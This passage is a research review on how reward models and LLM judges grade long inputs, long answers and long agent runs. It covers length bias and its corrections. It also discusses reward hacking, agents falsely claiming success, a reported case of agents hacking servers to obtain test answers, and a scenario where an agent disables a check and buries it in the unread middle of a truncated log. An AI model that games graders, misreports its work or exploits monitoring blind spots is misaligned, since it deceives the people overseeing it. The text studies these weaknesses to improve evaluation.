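Tang and colleagues also measured how training on the retrained grader's choices affects a model, which few studies of long-input grading do. Llama 3.1 8B wrote two answers to each of 4,000 long prompts, the grader chose one, and the model trained on the chosen answers. Its average on LongBench, a test of reading long documents, rose from 35.0 to 35.9 with the retrained grader and fell to 34.6 with the original. In the same experiment, Qwen3-8B started at 37.8, rose to 38.0 with the retrained grader, and fell to 37.5 with the original. Both models improved with the retrained grader and got worse with the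 original, but the differences are small and the paper gives only one result per setup.

### Errors inside long answers

Long-RewardBench tests graders on long source material, while Long-form RewardBench tests them on long answers, which average around 3,000 tokens and cover tasks such as writing, open-ended questions and maths. Except in maths, the grader has to pick the best of four answers.

The best of more than 20 graders, a small classifier with 3 billion parameters, scored 74.9%. Huang and colleagues conclude that graders are much worse at judging long answers than at general judging. Their table only weakly supports this, because most of the leading graders score about the same on long answers as on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench that uses short answers.

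Judges did much worse when they scored each answer separately. GPT-4o fell from 60.9% to 41.1%, partly because it often gave several answers the same score and the benchmark counts a tie with the best answer as a failure. The lower figure is more relevant to training methods that score each output separately. A finer scale may help by reducing ties. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, had judges score 16 short answers to each question. Typically, 10 to 15 answers shared the top score on a scale of 1 to 6, compared with two to four on a scale of 1 to 100.

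Huang and colleagues also ran a test similar to the one above. For 100 prompts, they had Gemini 2.5 write answers of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase into one copy of each answer, and a similar but acceptable sentence at the same point in the other copy. The acceptable sentence is a useful control because a grader might otherwise simply react to a sentence that seems out of place. The total of 7,200 pairs is consistent with one error per pair, with one possible position in the shortest answers and eight in the longest.

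The study tested only two graders. GPT-4o was most accurate on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally got worse as answers grew. It also missed more errors in the middle of an answer than at either end. An older Skywork classifier held up better as answers got longer, but it was better at catching errors near the end than earlier ones.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned to focus on late text because the two texts in a preference pair begin with the same prompt and differ only afterwards. The classifier's design could also contribute, since such models usually compute the score at the last token. A policy trained against this classifier would lose less reward for an early error, and one trained against GPT-4o would lose less for an error in the middle. Huang and colleagues didn't train a policy, so it is still unknown whether one would learn to put its errors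 in those places.

Huang and colleagues divided 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by length and trained two types of grader on each group. Graders that write their verdicts were generally more accurate after training on longer texts, while classifiers did about equally well with any group.

Chen and colleagues object that language models made most of the benchmark's labels, so a grader may score well by sharing those models' biases. GPT-4o wrote the criteria and scored the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the resulting choices. The objection applies less to the inserted errors, because the team knew which copy contained the error.

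### Why half of each response can be enough

The late part of a response seems to matter little in training a reward model. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, truncated every response in a preference dataset to a fixed share of its length, trained a small reward model on the result, and tested it on RewardBench. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent for three training datasets of mostly machine-written responses and for SHP, which contains human-written responses.

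| Dataset | Whole responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 55.62 |
| SHP | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 67.12 |

The gains on Skywork are too small to mean much, and overall accuracy stayed about the same despite large changes within categories. With only the first 40% of each response, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. Still, removing half of every response did little harm to overall accuracy on any of the four datasets.

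Qi and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. With GPT-4o as the judge, Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 21.5% to 24.9% after training on whole responses and to 25.2% after training on the first halves.

The likely explanation is that good responses in these datasets are usually good from the start. If two people write essays, the first page of each is often enough to tell whose is better. So the first halves of two responses predict which one people preferred, even if those people read both to the end.

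This doesn't show that a reward model can ignore late errors. Suppose that in 95 of 100 pairs the better response is better from its first sentence, and in the other five the responses are equally good until a mistake near the end of one. A grader that gets the 95 right and guesses on the rest will average 97.5%, even though it can't detect late mistakes. RewardBench is also poorly suited to testing for late mistakes, since its responses average 195 tokens, according to Chen and colleagues.

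Reinforcement learning may also make a response's opening a worse guide to the whole. If the grader mostly rewards good openings, the policy can learn to write better ones without improving what follows. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated responses may improve benchmark scores while moving models further from what people value.

### Graders in late 2026

Subramanian reran part of Long-RewardBench with newer judges and published the results in November 2026. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the number of pairs under each length. GPT-5.6 did about equally well with and without reasoning, and the table shows its results without reasoning. Kev-4B is a small decision model, which answers fixed questions with probabilities instead of writing text.

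| Judge | 4K (59 pairs) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) | 64K (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 |
| Kev-4B | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 44.4 |

The 2025 finding that judges perform no better than chance from about 4,000 tokens no longer holds for strong models. GPT-5.6's accuracy does not decline steadily with length, and some of its remaining errors may come from faulty labels, since it makes nearly as many at 4,000 tokens as at 32,000. The older result is still a reason for caution about small graders, which developers often choose for training because they are cheap. Kev-4B loses almost 20 points between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The last column is very weak evidence because a single pair changes the score by 11 points.

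Inputs that didn't fit also distort the new results. A decision model called d1-ultra scored 0% at 64,000 tokens because its window holds only 32,000, and Subramanian counted the rejected items as wrong. Across all lengths, it was correct on 73.8% of the items it answered.

In *General Decision Models* (2026), a decision model called Jev and two recent language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, were all still least accurate when the evidence was near the middle of the text. Those tests measured question answering, not grading, but a grader that checks an answer against a document also has to find evidence in it.

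Subramanian's rerun stopped at 64,000 tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that almost all of the 26 models it tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens were less accurate at the longer length. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell by 28 points. So a good result at 32,000 tokens is weak evidence that a model will do well at 128,000.

Strong judges also do worse when experts provide the labels. Chen and colleagues collected reports, surveys, stories and other outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens, with expert judgments of each. Their best setup, Qwen3-Max with a reference answer, agreed with the experts 67% of the time, and the average across all setups was 56%. Guessing wouldn't necessarily score 50%, because on some tasks a tie counts as wrong unless the experts also had a tie. Inputs too long for a judge's window also counted as wrong.

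Length explains only part of this. When Chen and colleagues divided each dataset into four groups by length, accuracy generally fell with length on three of the six datasets and followed no common pattern on the others. When the task was to check a final answer, giving the judge a reference answer raised average accuracy from 55% to 82%. Many of the errors on that task therefore came from lacking the right answer.

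In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly about general software settings, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Human graders gave it 5.87, while Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26. Chen and colleagues think Qwen3-Max treated broad coverage as a sign of quality.

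## Telling a preference for length from a judgement of quality

Length bias is a grader's tendency to score answers by length even when length doesn't reflect quality. It is hard to measure because longer answers often do contain more of what the user needs. Wang and colleagues report that the most common form of reward hacking is exploiting writing style, especially length, and that length bias also affects reward models that score individual reasoning steps.

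### How length enters the score

The bias probably starts with the people who rate answers. Someone comparing two answers about tax law may be unable to check every claim but can easily see which answer covers more points and seems to have taken more work. If raters treat length as a sign of quality, the longer answer will win slightly more often than it should.

A reward model then learns this pattern, because length is easy to detect and helps predict the raters' choices. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a shortcut. A reward model that relies on length can do well on new ratings that share the bias, so an ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the problem.

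Training can turn a slight preference for longer answers into a large increase in length. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used a dialogue dataset in which the preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. A language model trained on these pairs wrote answers about twice as long.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how this can happen. Suppose the starting model's answers average 100 tokens, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation s of 50, and the reward model adds a points for every token. The best policy's answers are then longer on average by

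a · s² / β

With a = 0.002, the reward model gives a 52.5% chance that people prefer an answer 50 tokens longer, all else being equal. Few developers would notice such a small preference. But with β = 0.05, the value in Shen and colleagues' experiments, the average length doubles, rising by 100 tokens (0.002 × 2,500 / 0.05). Training usually stops before reaching the best policy, so the real increase may be smaller.

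### The early findings

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models on three preference datasets and found that reward scores rose strongly with length in all three. On WebGPT, a set of questions with long answers, the average output length grew from 100 tokens to 230.

They then sorted outputs into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward remained when outputs of similar length were compared. The figure was 27% on a dialogue dataset and 53% on a set of technical questions, where outputs were already near the length limit. The 2% is uncertain because few WebGPT outputs from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the WebGPT figure was 15%.

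Shen and colleagues found a similar correlation when they scored 4,000 outputs with a reward model trained on human ratings of dialogue. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) tested LLM judges. GPT-4's choice usually matched people's when they preferred the longer answer, but much less often when they preferred the shorter one. On a measure of this gap where zero means no bias, GPT-4 scored 0.33 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.43.

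### Are the longer answers better?

People may be right to value fuller answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. Scores would correlate with length whether graders preferred length itself or the useful content in longer answers, so the correlation can't show which they prefer. Comparing answers of equal length doesn't show this either. If training taught a policy to add useful facts, its answers would get longer, and most of the gain would disappear in that comparison.

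Singhal and colleagues also trained models with a reward that depended only on how close an output came to a target length L:

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

On WebGPT, LLM judges preferred the outputs of a model rewarded only for length to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained with the real reward model. Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models hardly beat a simple rule about length.

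The judges weren't simply choosing the longer text, though. In the same paper, the longest of eight answers sampled from the starting model was longer than the length-trained model's answers (141 tokens compared with 118) but won only 48% of the time. Training towards a target length must have changed something else the judges liked, perhaps the amount of detail.

Saito and colleagues' comparison shows whether a judge favours length more than people do. But if people have the same bias, a judge that copies them perfectly will appear to have none.

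A more direct test is to change an answer's length, keep everything that matters the same, and see whether the grader's verdict changes. Maths problems suit this test because a correct solution stays correct with a longer explanation.

### A test with padded solutions

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. They had a small Llama model attempt each problem in GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions, 100 times, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times longer, with the same answer. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose correct ones 477.

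The table gives the percentage of questions on which each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. An unbiased model should do equally well with the concise and verbose versions. The last two columns show the results after a correction that Fein and colleagues propose.

| Reward model | Concise | Verbose | Concise, corrected | Verbose, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
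| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

The older model, DeBERTa, does far better when the correct solution is the longer one, while all four newer models do better when it is the shorter one. DeBERTa was guessing when the two solutions had similar lengths, so its 83.7% doesn't reflect skill at maths. It would probably prefer a long wrong solution just as readily, but the test didn't include any.

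Fein and colleagues think the newer models' developers overcorrected when they chose training data to remove the preference for long answers. That is plausible, but Fein and colleagues didn't test it by training models with and without this data. Marking a solution down for padding is reasonable up to a point, and the rewriting may have introduced some mistakes. But neither padding nor a few mistakes would easily explain why AllenAI's model so often ranked a wrong answer above a right one.

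On RewardBench 2, newer reward models' scores still rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. The maths result doesn't show that these models penalise length in general, because that test added only padding. Some questions need longer answers, and better answers to them may contain more. A reward model's correlation with length is therefore a poor measure of its bias, and can even have the opposite sign.

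The correction works on the reward model's internal state h, the list of numbers from which it computes its score. Fein and colleagues average h over verbose solutions and over concise ones, take the difference, and scale it to length one to get a direction p. They then remove that direction before the model computes its score:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

This needs no retraining. It closed most of the gap for three of the newer models, although the improvement for Skywork-Llama was too small to rule out chance. DeBERTa's accuracy on the verbose solutions fell to roughly chance, as expected if its scores there depended only on length. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

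### Taking length out of the score

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per token:

r′(y) = r(y) − α · |y|

The developer has to choose α, and a value that suits the starting model's outputs may not suit the longer ones it writes later.

Park and colleagues put the same term into the loss for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference pairs. If w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one, the loss is

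−log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] + α(|w| − |l|) )

At the start of training π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and only the length term remains. With α = 0.01, a pair whose preferred answer is 50 tokens longer gets a weight of 1 − σ(0.5) = 0.38 in the update, instead of 0.5. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62, so the model learns more from pairs in which people chose the shorter answer.

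The length term kept answers much closer to their original length. Park and colleagues also compared the models trained with it to models whose answers a stronger KL penalty had kept equally short. On the dialogue data, the models with the length term had win rates nearly 20% higher, with GPT-4 as the judge.

*ODIN* (2024) separates length from quality inside the reward model, which produces two scores, r_Q for quality and r_L for length. Their sum has to predict people's choices. An extra loss pushes the length score to follow length and the quality score to ignore it:

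|ρ(r_Q, |y|)| − ρ(r_L, |y|)

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of responses. Another term keeps the two scores from relying on the same internal features. Policy training then uses only r_Q.

In the test data, people preferred the longer response in 66% of pairs. The ordinary reward model was right on 86.8% of those pairs but on only 39.3% of the rest, which is worse than guessing. ODIN was right on 82.4% of the first group and 45.4% of the second, and its overall accuracy was almost the same as the ordinary model's (69.2% compared with 70.1%).

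These figures also show that the ordinary model chose the longer response in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%, which is still more often than people did. Yet the correlation between ODIN's quality score and length was almost zero, at −0.03, probably because the correlation mixes answers to different prompts. A score can be unrelated to length across a whole dataset and still favour the longer of two answers to the same question.

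A straight-line correction can also have the wrong shape. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, train a small network f to predict the reward from length alone, then train the reward model with the loss

L_preference + |ρ(r, f(|y|))|

The first term is the usual loss for predicting people's choices, and the second penalizes any correlation with the fitted curve. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps. The curve rose steeply for short responses, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly for very long ones.

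Suppose length adds one point to an answer's score over the first 100 tokens and nothing after that. A penalty of 0.01 points per token cancels that gain for a 100-token answer, but it takes five points off a 500-token answer that had gained only one, which creates a bias against long answers.

Such corrections usually lower accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer response. Zhao and colleagues argue that this needn't mean the reward model has got worse at judging quality, since a rule that always chose the longer response would score 100% on those pairs. That is a fair point, but the drop could also mean that the corrected model ignores useful detail. Someone would have to check what the extra text contained to know which explanation is right.

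### Length-controlled win rates

Length can also distort the evaluation of a trained model. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed opponent, using an LLM judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a formula to the judge's verdicts to estimate what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long:

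P(model wins) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψγ )

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the opponent, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. φ measures how much length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra token matters less once an answer is much longer than the other. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average over the instructions.

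For example, suppose θ = −0.2, φ = 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61. If we leave out the difficulty of the instruction, the predicted win rate is σ(−0.2 + 0.61) = 60%. Without the length term it is σ(−0.2) = 45%, so the model wins most comparisons only because its answers are longer.

Dubois and colleagues tested AlpacaEval's correction for length by asking a version of GPT-4 for concise, standard or detailed answers, then comparing each set with the model's standard answers. Without the correction, the win rates were 22.9% for concise answers, 50.0% for standard ones and 64.3% for detailed ones. With it, they were 41.9%, 50.0% and 51.6%. The correction also raised AlpacaEval's correlation with the Chatbot Arena rankings from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase fell just short of the usual standard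 for statistical significance.

The formula corrects for length whether it comes from padding or useful detail. If an extra example makes a model's answers better, it also makes them longer, so the correction may remove some of the credit for it.

Without a safeguard, a developer could also manipulate the correction by cutting short the answers to questions the model handles badly. The formula would then attribute their low scores to length. Dubois and colleagues limit this by keeping φ small unless the data strongly support a larger value, so the formula first attributes poor results to the model.

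### Where the pressure goes next

Length is one of several visible features that can raise a score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects for paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. If a developer corrects only for length, the model being trained may learn to raise its score through another feature.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of shift during training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They did four runs each with λ set to 0, 4 and 8.

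As the penalty increased, the average response fell from 204 tokens to 170. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with open answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes.

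Correcting for length can raise confidence even if the grader values confidence exactly as much as before. Suppose longer answers tend to hedge more, so that length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5 in the starting model's outputs. Measure both in standard deviations, and let the grader give 1 point for each unit of length and 0.5 for each unit of confidence. With β = 1 and normally distributed features, the best policy changes as follows:

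| Grader | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards length and confidence | 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.75 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 |
| Rewards only confidence | −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 | +0.5 |

Before the correction, the reward for length encouraged enough hedging to cancel out the reward for confidence. After it, nothing holds confidence back.

This fits the experiment, but brevity alone could also have made the model more confident and less accurate, because shorter answers leave less room for hedging and for working through a question. Fein and colleagues did find that reward models penalise hedging. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to repeat the training with a reward model that doesn't reward confidence.

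Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't always reveal such a shift. They keep the reward model, the correction and the test responses the same and vary only the starting model. Depending on the starting model, the correction can succeed, succeed with a side effect, move the pressure to another feature, or overcorrect and make the policy worse. Because the test responses are the same in all four cases, no statistic computed from them can tell the cases apart, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response.

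A second theorem states that comparing the policies trained with and without the correction is enough if the tester measures true quality and every feature that might be exploited. This follows almost directly from the paper's definitions of the four outcomes, and in practice nobody has a complete list of those features. The theorem still gives developers a useful minimum. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying a correction with at least two starting models, using best-of-N selection or a short training run, and reporting correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user).

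They also retested a published correction that fits a curve to length and reward. Across a whole set of prompts, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. ODIN's near-zero correlation has the same difficulty. Correlation among answers to the same prompt matters because best-of-N and GRPO both compare such answers.

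None of the 30 studies of bias correction that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to rule out that the bias had shifted to another feature. The survey includes Fein and colleagues' correction. When Lamparth and colleagues retested that correction, it lowered quality for one of the five reward models.

### When shorter reasoning costs accuracy

Rubrics can encourage length even when the judge has no preference for longer answers. A rubric is a list of things a good answer should contain, and the reward is often the share of items the answer satisfies. Adding another fact may satisfy another item and usually won't lower the reward.

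*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained a model this way to answer questions about long documents. The test was CL-bench, which has 1,899 tasks and counts an answer as correct only if it satisfies every item in its rubric. The table compares the model before this training with three versions trained on different rewards. Lengths are median token counts.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning length | Answer length |
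|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.80 | 7,626 | 1,492 |
| Share of rubric items satisfied | 24.60 | 10,481 | 2,569 |
| Same, with a length penalty | 20.91 | 4,012 | 1,754 |
| Average of that share and a score for satisfying every item | 22.80 | 14,398 | 2,116 |

With the ordinary rubric reward, answers became 72% longer and accuracy rose by 1.8 points. The model also failed about 2% more often on items that required it not to invent information. The paper suggests that the model was writing more to satisfy more items, and made some false statements as a result.

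The length penalty removed the gain in accuracy and left the model less accurate than it was at the start. But the penalty applied to the reasoning before the answer, not to the answer. It began at 8,000 tokens and grew until the reward reached zero at 16,000, so it affected nearly half of the starting model's outputs. Reasoning then fell to about 4,000 tokens, much shorter than it needed to be to avoid the penalty. The most likely explanation for the lower accuracy is that the model stopped doing some of the work the tasks required.

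This doesn't show that the longer answers were justified. The penalized model's answers were still longer than the starting model's, and no run penalized answer length alone. More reasoning doesn't guarantee better results either, since the model in the last row reasoned longest and did no better than the starting model. The differences are also fairly small. With 1,899 tasks, the 1.8-point gain could be chance, though the 3.7-point gap between the runs with and without the penalty is harder to explain that way.

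## Grading long agent runs from logs, excerpts and final states

An agent run is the full record of an AI agent's work on a task, including its commands and clicks, the pages or error messages that came back, and usually a closing message to the user. Much of this text comes from websites and programs, so a run can be very long even if the agent writes little. The logs in *Auto-Eval Judge* (Bhonsle, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) were generally more than 2,000 lines long. If a grader can't take in the whole run, the developer has to choose which part to send.

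### What each choice leaves out

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug and run the full test suite. Halfway through a run of 100 steps, the agent deletes an unrelated file. It never runs the full suite, but it says in its closing message that every test passed. The table shows what a grader could notice from different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Deleted file (side effect) | Tests never run (skipped step) | "Every test passed" (unsupported claim) |
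|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | No | No | Can read the claim but not check it |
| Final state only | Only by comparing all files with the originals | No, unless test runs leave a trace | Doesn't receive the claim |
| Last few screenshots | Probably not | Can't tell whether the tests ran earlier | Can check it only if the tests ran last |
| Selected screenshots | Probably not, since the file is irrelevant to the task | Can't tell whether the selection missed the tests | Can check it only if the selection includes the tests |
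| Beginning and end of the log | No | Can't tell whether the tests ran in the middle | Can check it only if the tests ran near either end |
| Whole run | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A grader can be sure from the log that a step never happened only if it sees the whole log. If it sees only part, it can't tell a skipped step from one recorded in the part it didn't see, so it has to guess, like the graders in Lang and colleagues' model who had to interpret a silent log.

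A grader can judge some tasks from the final answer alone, such as a factual question with a known answer. The final answer is much weaker evidence when it is a claim about what the agent did.

Checking the final state avoids relying on the agent's word, but it doesn't show how the agent reached that state. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point to a security incident at OpenAI in which agents hacked third-party servers to get the answers to a test. They also object that an agent that fails at its first subgoal gets the same zero as one that fails at its ninth.

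Benchmarks differ in the evidence they use, even for the same agent. *FocusMem* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) tested web agents on five benchmarks with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. On two, the judge compared the final answer with a reference. On the third, it checked the answer or chosen product against the user's requirements. On the fourth, it also received the last few screenshots, and on the fifth, it received selected screenshots. A run that reached the 15-step cap without an answer failed automatically without going to the judge.

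Zhang and colleagues separately checked whether websites had blocked the agent, using at most 12 evenly spaced steps from each run, always including the first and last. This leaves out 3 steps of a 15-step run, but would leave out 138 of a 150-step run.

A developer can also search the log for relevant excerpts. Bhonsle and colleagues compared two judges. The first received only the final output. The second turned the task into yes-or-no questions, divided the log into 300-token pieces and retrieved the pieces relevant to each question. The second judge agreed with people on 26 of 42 general-assistant tasks and 28 of 38 programming tasks, while the first agreed on 24 in each set. These differences are small, and a judge that passed every programming task would also have been right on 28, because the agent had completed 28. The search also introduced a new kind of error, because it sometimes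 returned a passage from the agent's plan, which the judge took as proof that the agent had carried out the plan.

### Final, complete and selected screenshots

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, compared judges on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. Six web agents attempted the tasks, and at least two people labelled each run as a success or failure. A third person settled disagreements.

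The team's own judge, WebJudge, first lists the requirements in the task. It then describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. Finally, it bases its verdict on the requirements, the most relevant screenshots and the list of actions. The table shows how often three judges agreed with people, averaged across agents, with two models doing the judging.

| Judge | Evidence | GPT-4o (%) | o4-mini (%) |
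|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Evaluation | Final screenshot and actions | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| WebVoyager | Full set of screenshots and final answer | 73.9 | 78.7 |
| WebJudge | Selected screenshots and actions | 83.6 | 85.7 |

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the agents failed about 61% of the time, and a judge that always answered "failure" would have agreed with people that often. A fourth judge, from AgentTrek, agreed with people on 66.9% of runs from the three agents it could handle, which is less than the 70.4% that always answering "failure" would have scored on those runs.

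The judges also differ in more than which screenshots they receive. WebVoyager's judge gets the agent's final answer but not its actions, and Xue and colleagues attribute many of the judge's errors to false statements in those answers. So the table doesn't show that sending every screenshot is worse than sending only the last one.

With o4-mini, the final-screenshot judge did almost as well as WebJudge on an agent called Agent-E (85.7% compared with 86.3%), but it fell about 10 points behind on OpenAI's Operator, whose runs often had more than 100 screenshots (73.3% compared with 83.7%). Both older judges agreed with people much less as Operator's runs got longer, while WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high even at 80 steps.

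WebJudge needs a separate model call for every screenshot, which is expensive for long runs. The team therefore trained a small 7-billion-parameter model to select the screenshots, so each run needs only two calls to the larger model. Average agreement rose slightly, to 87.0%, and was also high on three agents whose runs the team left out of the training data.

Selecting screenshots by relevance to the task probably removes much of the evidence of side effects. If an agent signs the user up for a newsletter while booking a table, the sign-up page has little to do with the booking, so its screenshot may be left out. The list of actions may still reveal the sign-up, but only if the judge can tell what a click did without seeing the page.

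WebJudge also leaves out the agent's final answer, because some agents don't give one and the answers others give often contain false statements. That makes sense for a booking, but if the user asked for a price, the judge could see the correct price in a screenshot and pass an agent that reported a different one.

### Judges that believe the agent

An agent's own account can mislead a judge even when the judge has other evidence. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs by four web agents and had experts label each one for success, side effects and repeated actions. It tested 12 LLM judges, mainly on precision, the share of runs judged successful that really were.

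The most precise judge, GPT-4o with a text description of the final page, reached 69.8% precision. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks were more precise, at 83.8%, but passed only 55.9% of the successful runs. For example, one check rejected a correct answer because the agent had written a full sentence instead of just the name of a national park.

A judge based on Llama 3.3 had a precision of 52.5% when it received summaries of how the page changed at each step of the run, and 67.7% when it received the final page and a different prompt. The prompts may explain part of this gap, but a summary can also omit a detail needed to judge the run.

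The team then gave the judge, GPT-4o mini, the agent's actions and reasoning and varied only what it received about the final page. Recall in the table is the share of real successes, or real side effects, that the judge found. All figures are percentages.

| Final page | Precision, success | Recall, success | Precision, side effects | Recall, side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sent | 60.7 | 73.9 | 7.2 | 76.4 |
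| Screenshot | 64.5 | 78.3 | 6.6 | 31.9 |
| Text description | 61.5 | 86.1 | 7.2 | 70.8 |
| Both | 62.1 | 81.7 | 6.5 | 31.9 |

The final page raised the judge's precision by less than four points, so the judge must have based most of its verdicts on the agent's account. It was hardly usable for detecting side effects, because about 13 of every 14 warnings were false alarms, whatever evidence it had. With the screenshot, it found fewer than half as many real side effects as without it.

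Lù and colleagues describe several runs in which the judge accepted a false account. One agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated this claim in its explanation. In another run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but described it as the right one, and a judge without the screenshot could not detect the error. A third agent put a box of cereal in the cart without buying it, and the judge wrote that the agent had completed the purchase.

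If a judge with 70% precision decided which agent runs to reward in training, three in ten of the rewarded runs would be failures. If a confident claim of success makes the judge more likely to pass a failed run, training will favour such claims, including false ones. Lù and colleagues didn't train an agent on these verdicts, so this is a prediction.

Xue and colleagues later tested WebJudge on the same collection of runs. With GPT-4o, its precision was 73.7%, about four points higher than that of the original study's best judge, which used the same version of GPT-4o. WebJudge may have been more precise partly because it doesn't receive the agent's reasoning. With o4-mini, its precision rose to 82.0%, but it became too strict and underestimated how often the agents succeeded.

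### Keeping the beginning and end of a log

Agents that work in a terminal, where they type commands and get text back, produce logs that software can easily cut. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave their judges each step's message, command and output, without the agent's private reasoning. If a log exceeded the token budget, they cut the middle, using 25% of the budget for the beginning and 75% for the end.

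Their smaller budget of 48,000 tokens keeps 12,000 tokens from the beginning and 36,000 from the end, so a log of 100,000 tokens loses the 52,000 in between. The split makes some sense, because the beginning contains the task and the end usually contains the agent's last checks. The judge's instructions were also to distrust the agent's claims of success and look for evidence in the log. But for a long run, that evidence may be in the part the software removed.

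Suvarna and colleagues used these judges to pick the best of 32 runs by a small model. On the first benchmark, a random run passed 42.0% of the time. The strongest judge, GLM-5.2, picked a passing run 64.6% of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 85.0%. On a harder benchmark with a budget of 128,000 tokens, the figures were 21.6%, 44.0% and 56.2%. Judges with 9 billion parameters did 7 to 10 points worse than GLM-5.2. All of the judges worked under the same cutting rule, so lost text alone can't explain the difference between them. The study didn't compare this rule with another split or with complete logs, so it doesn't show how much the missing middle reduced the judges' accuracy.

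In training, omitting the middle of a log could be riskier than omitting the end, because training shapes hidden steps that affect what the grader sees later. An agent that disables a failing check at step 50 can push that step out of view by producing another 36,000 tokens of output. It may do so without any tendency to hide things, since long tasks produce a lot of output anyway.

### Sending every step

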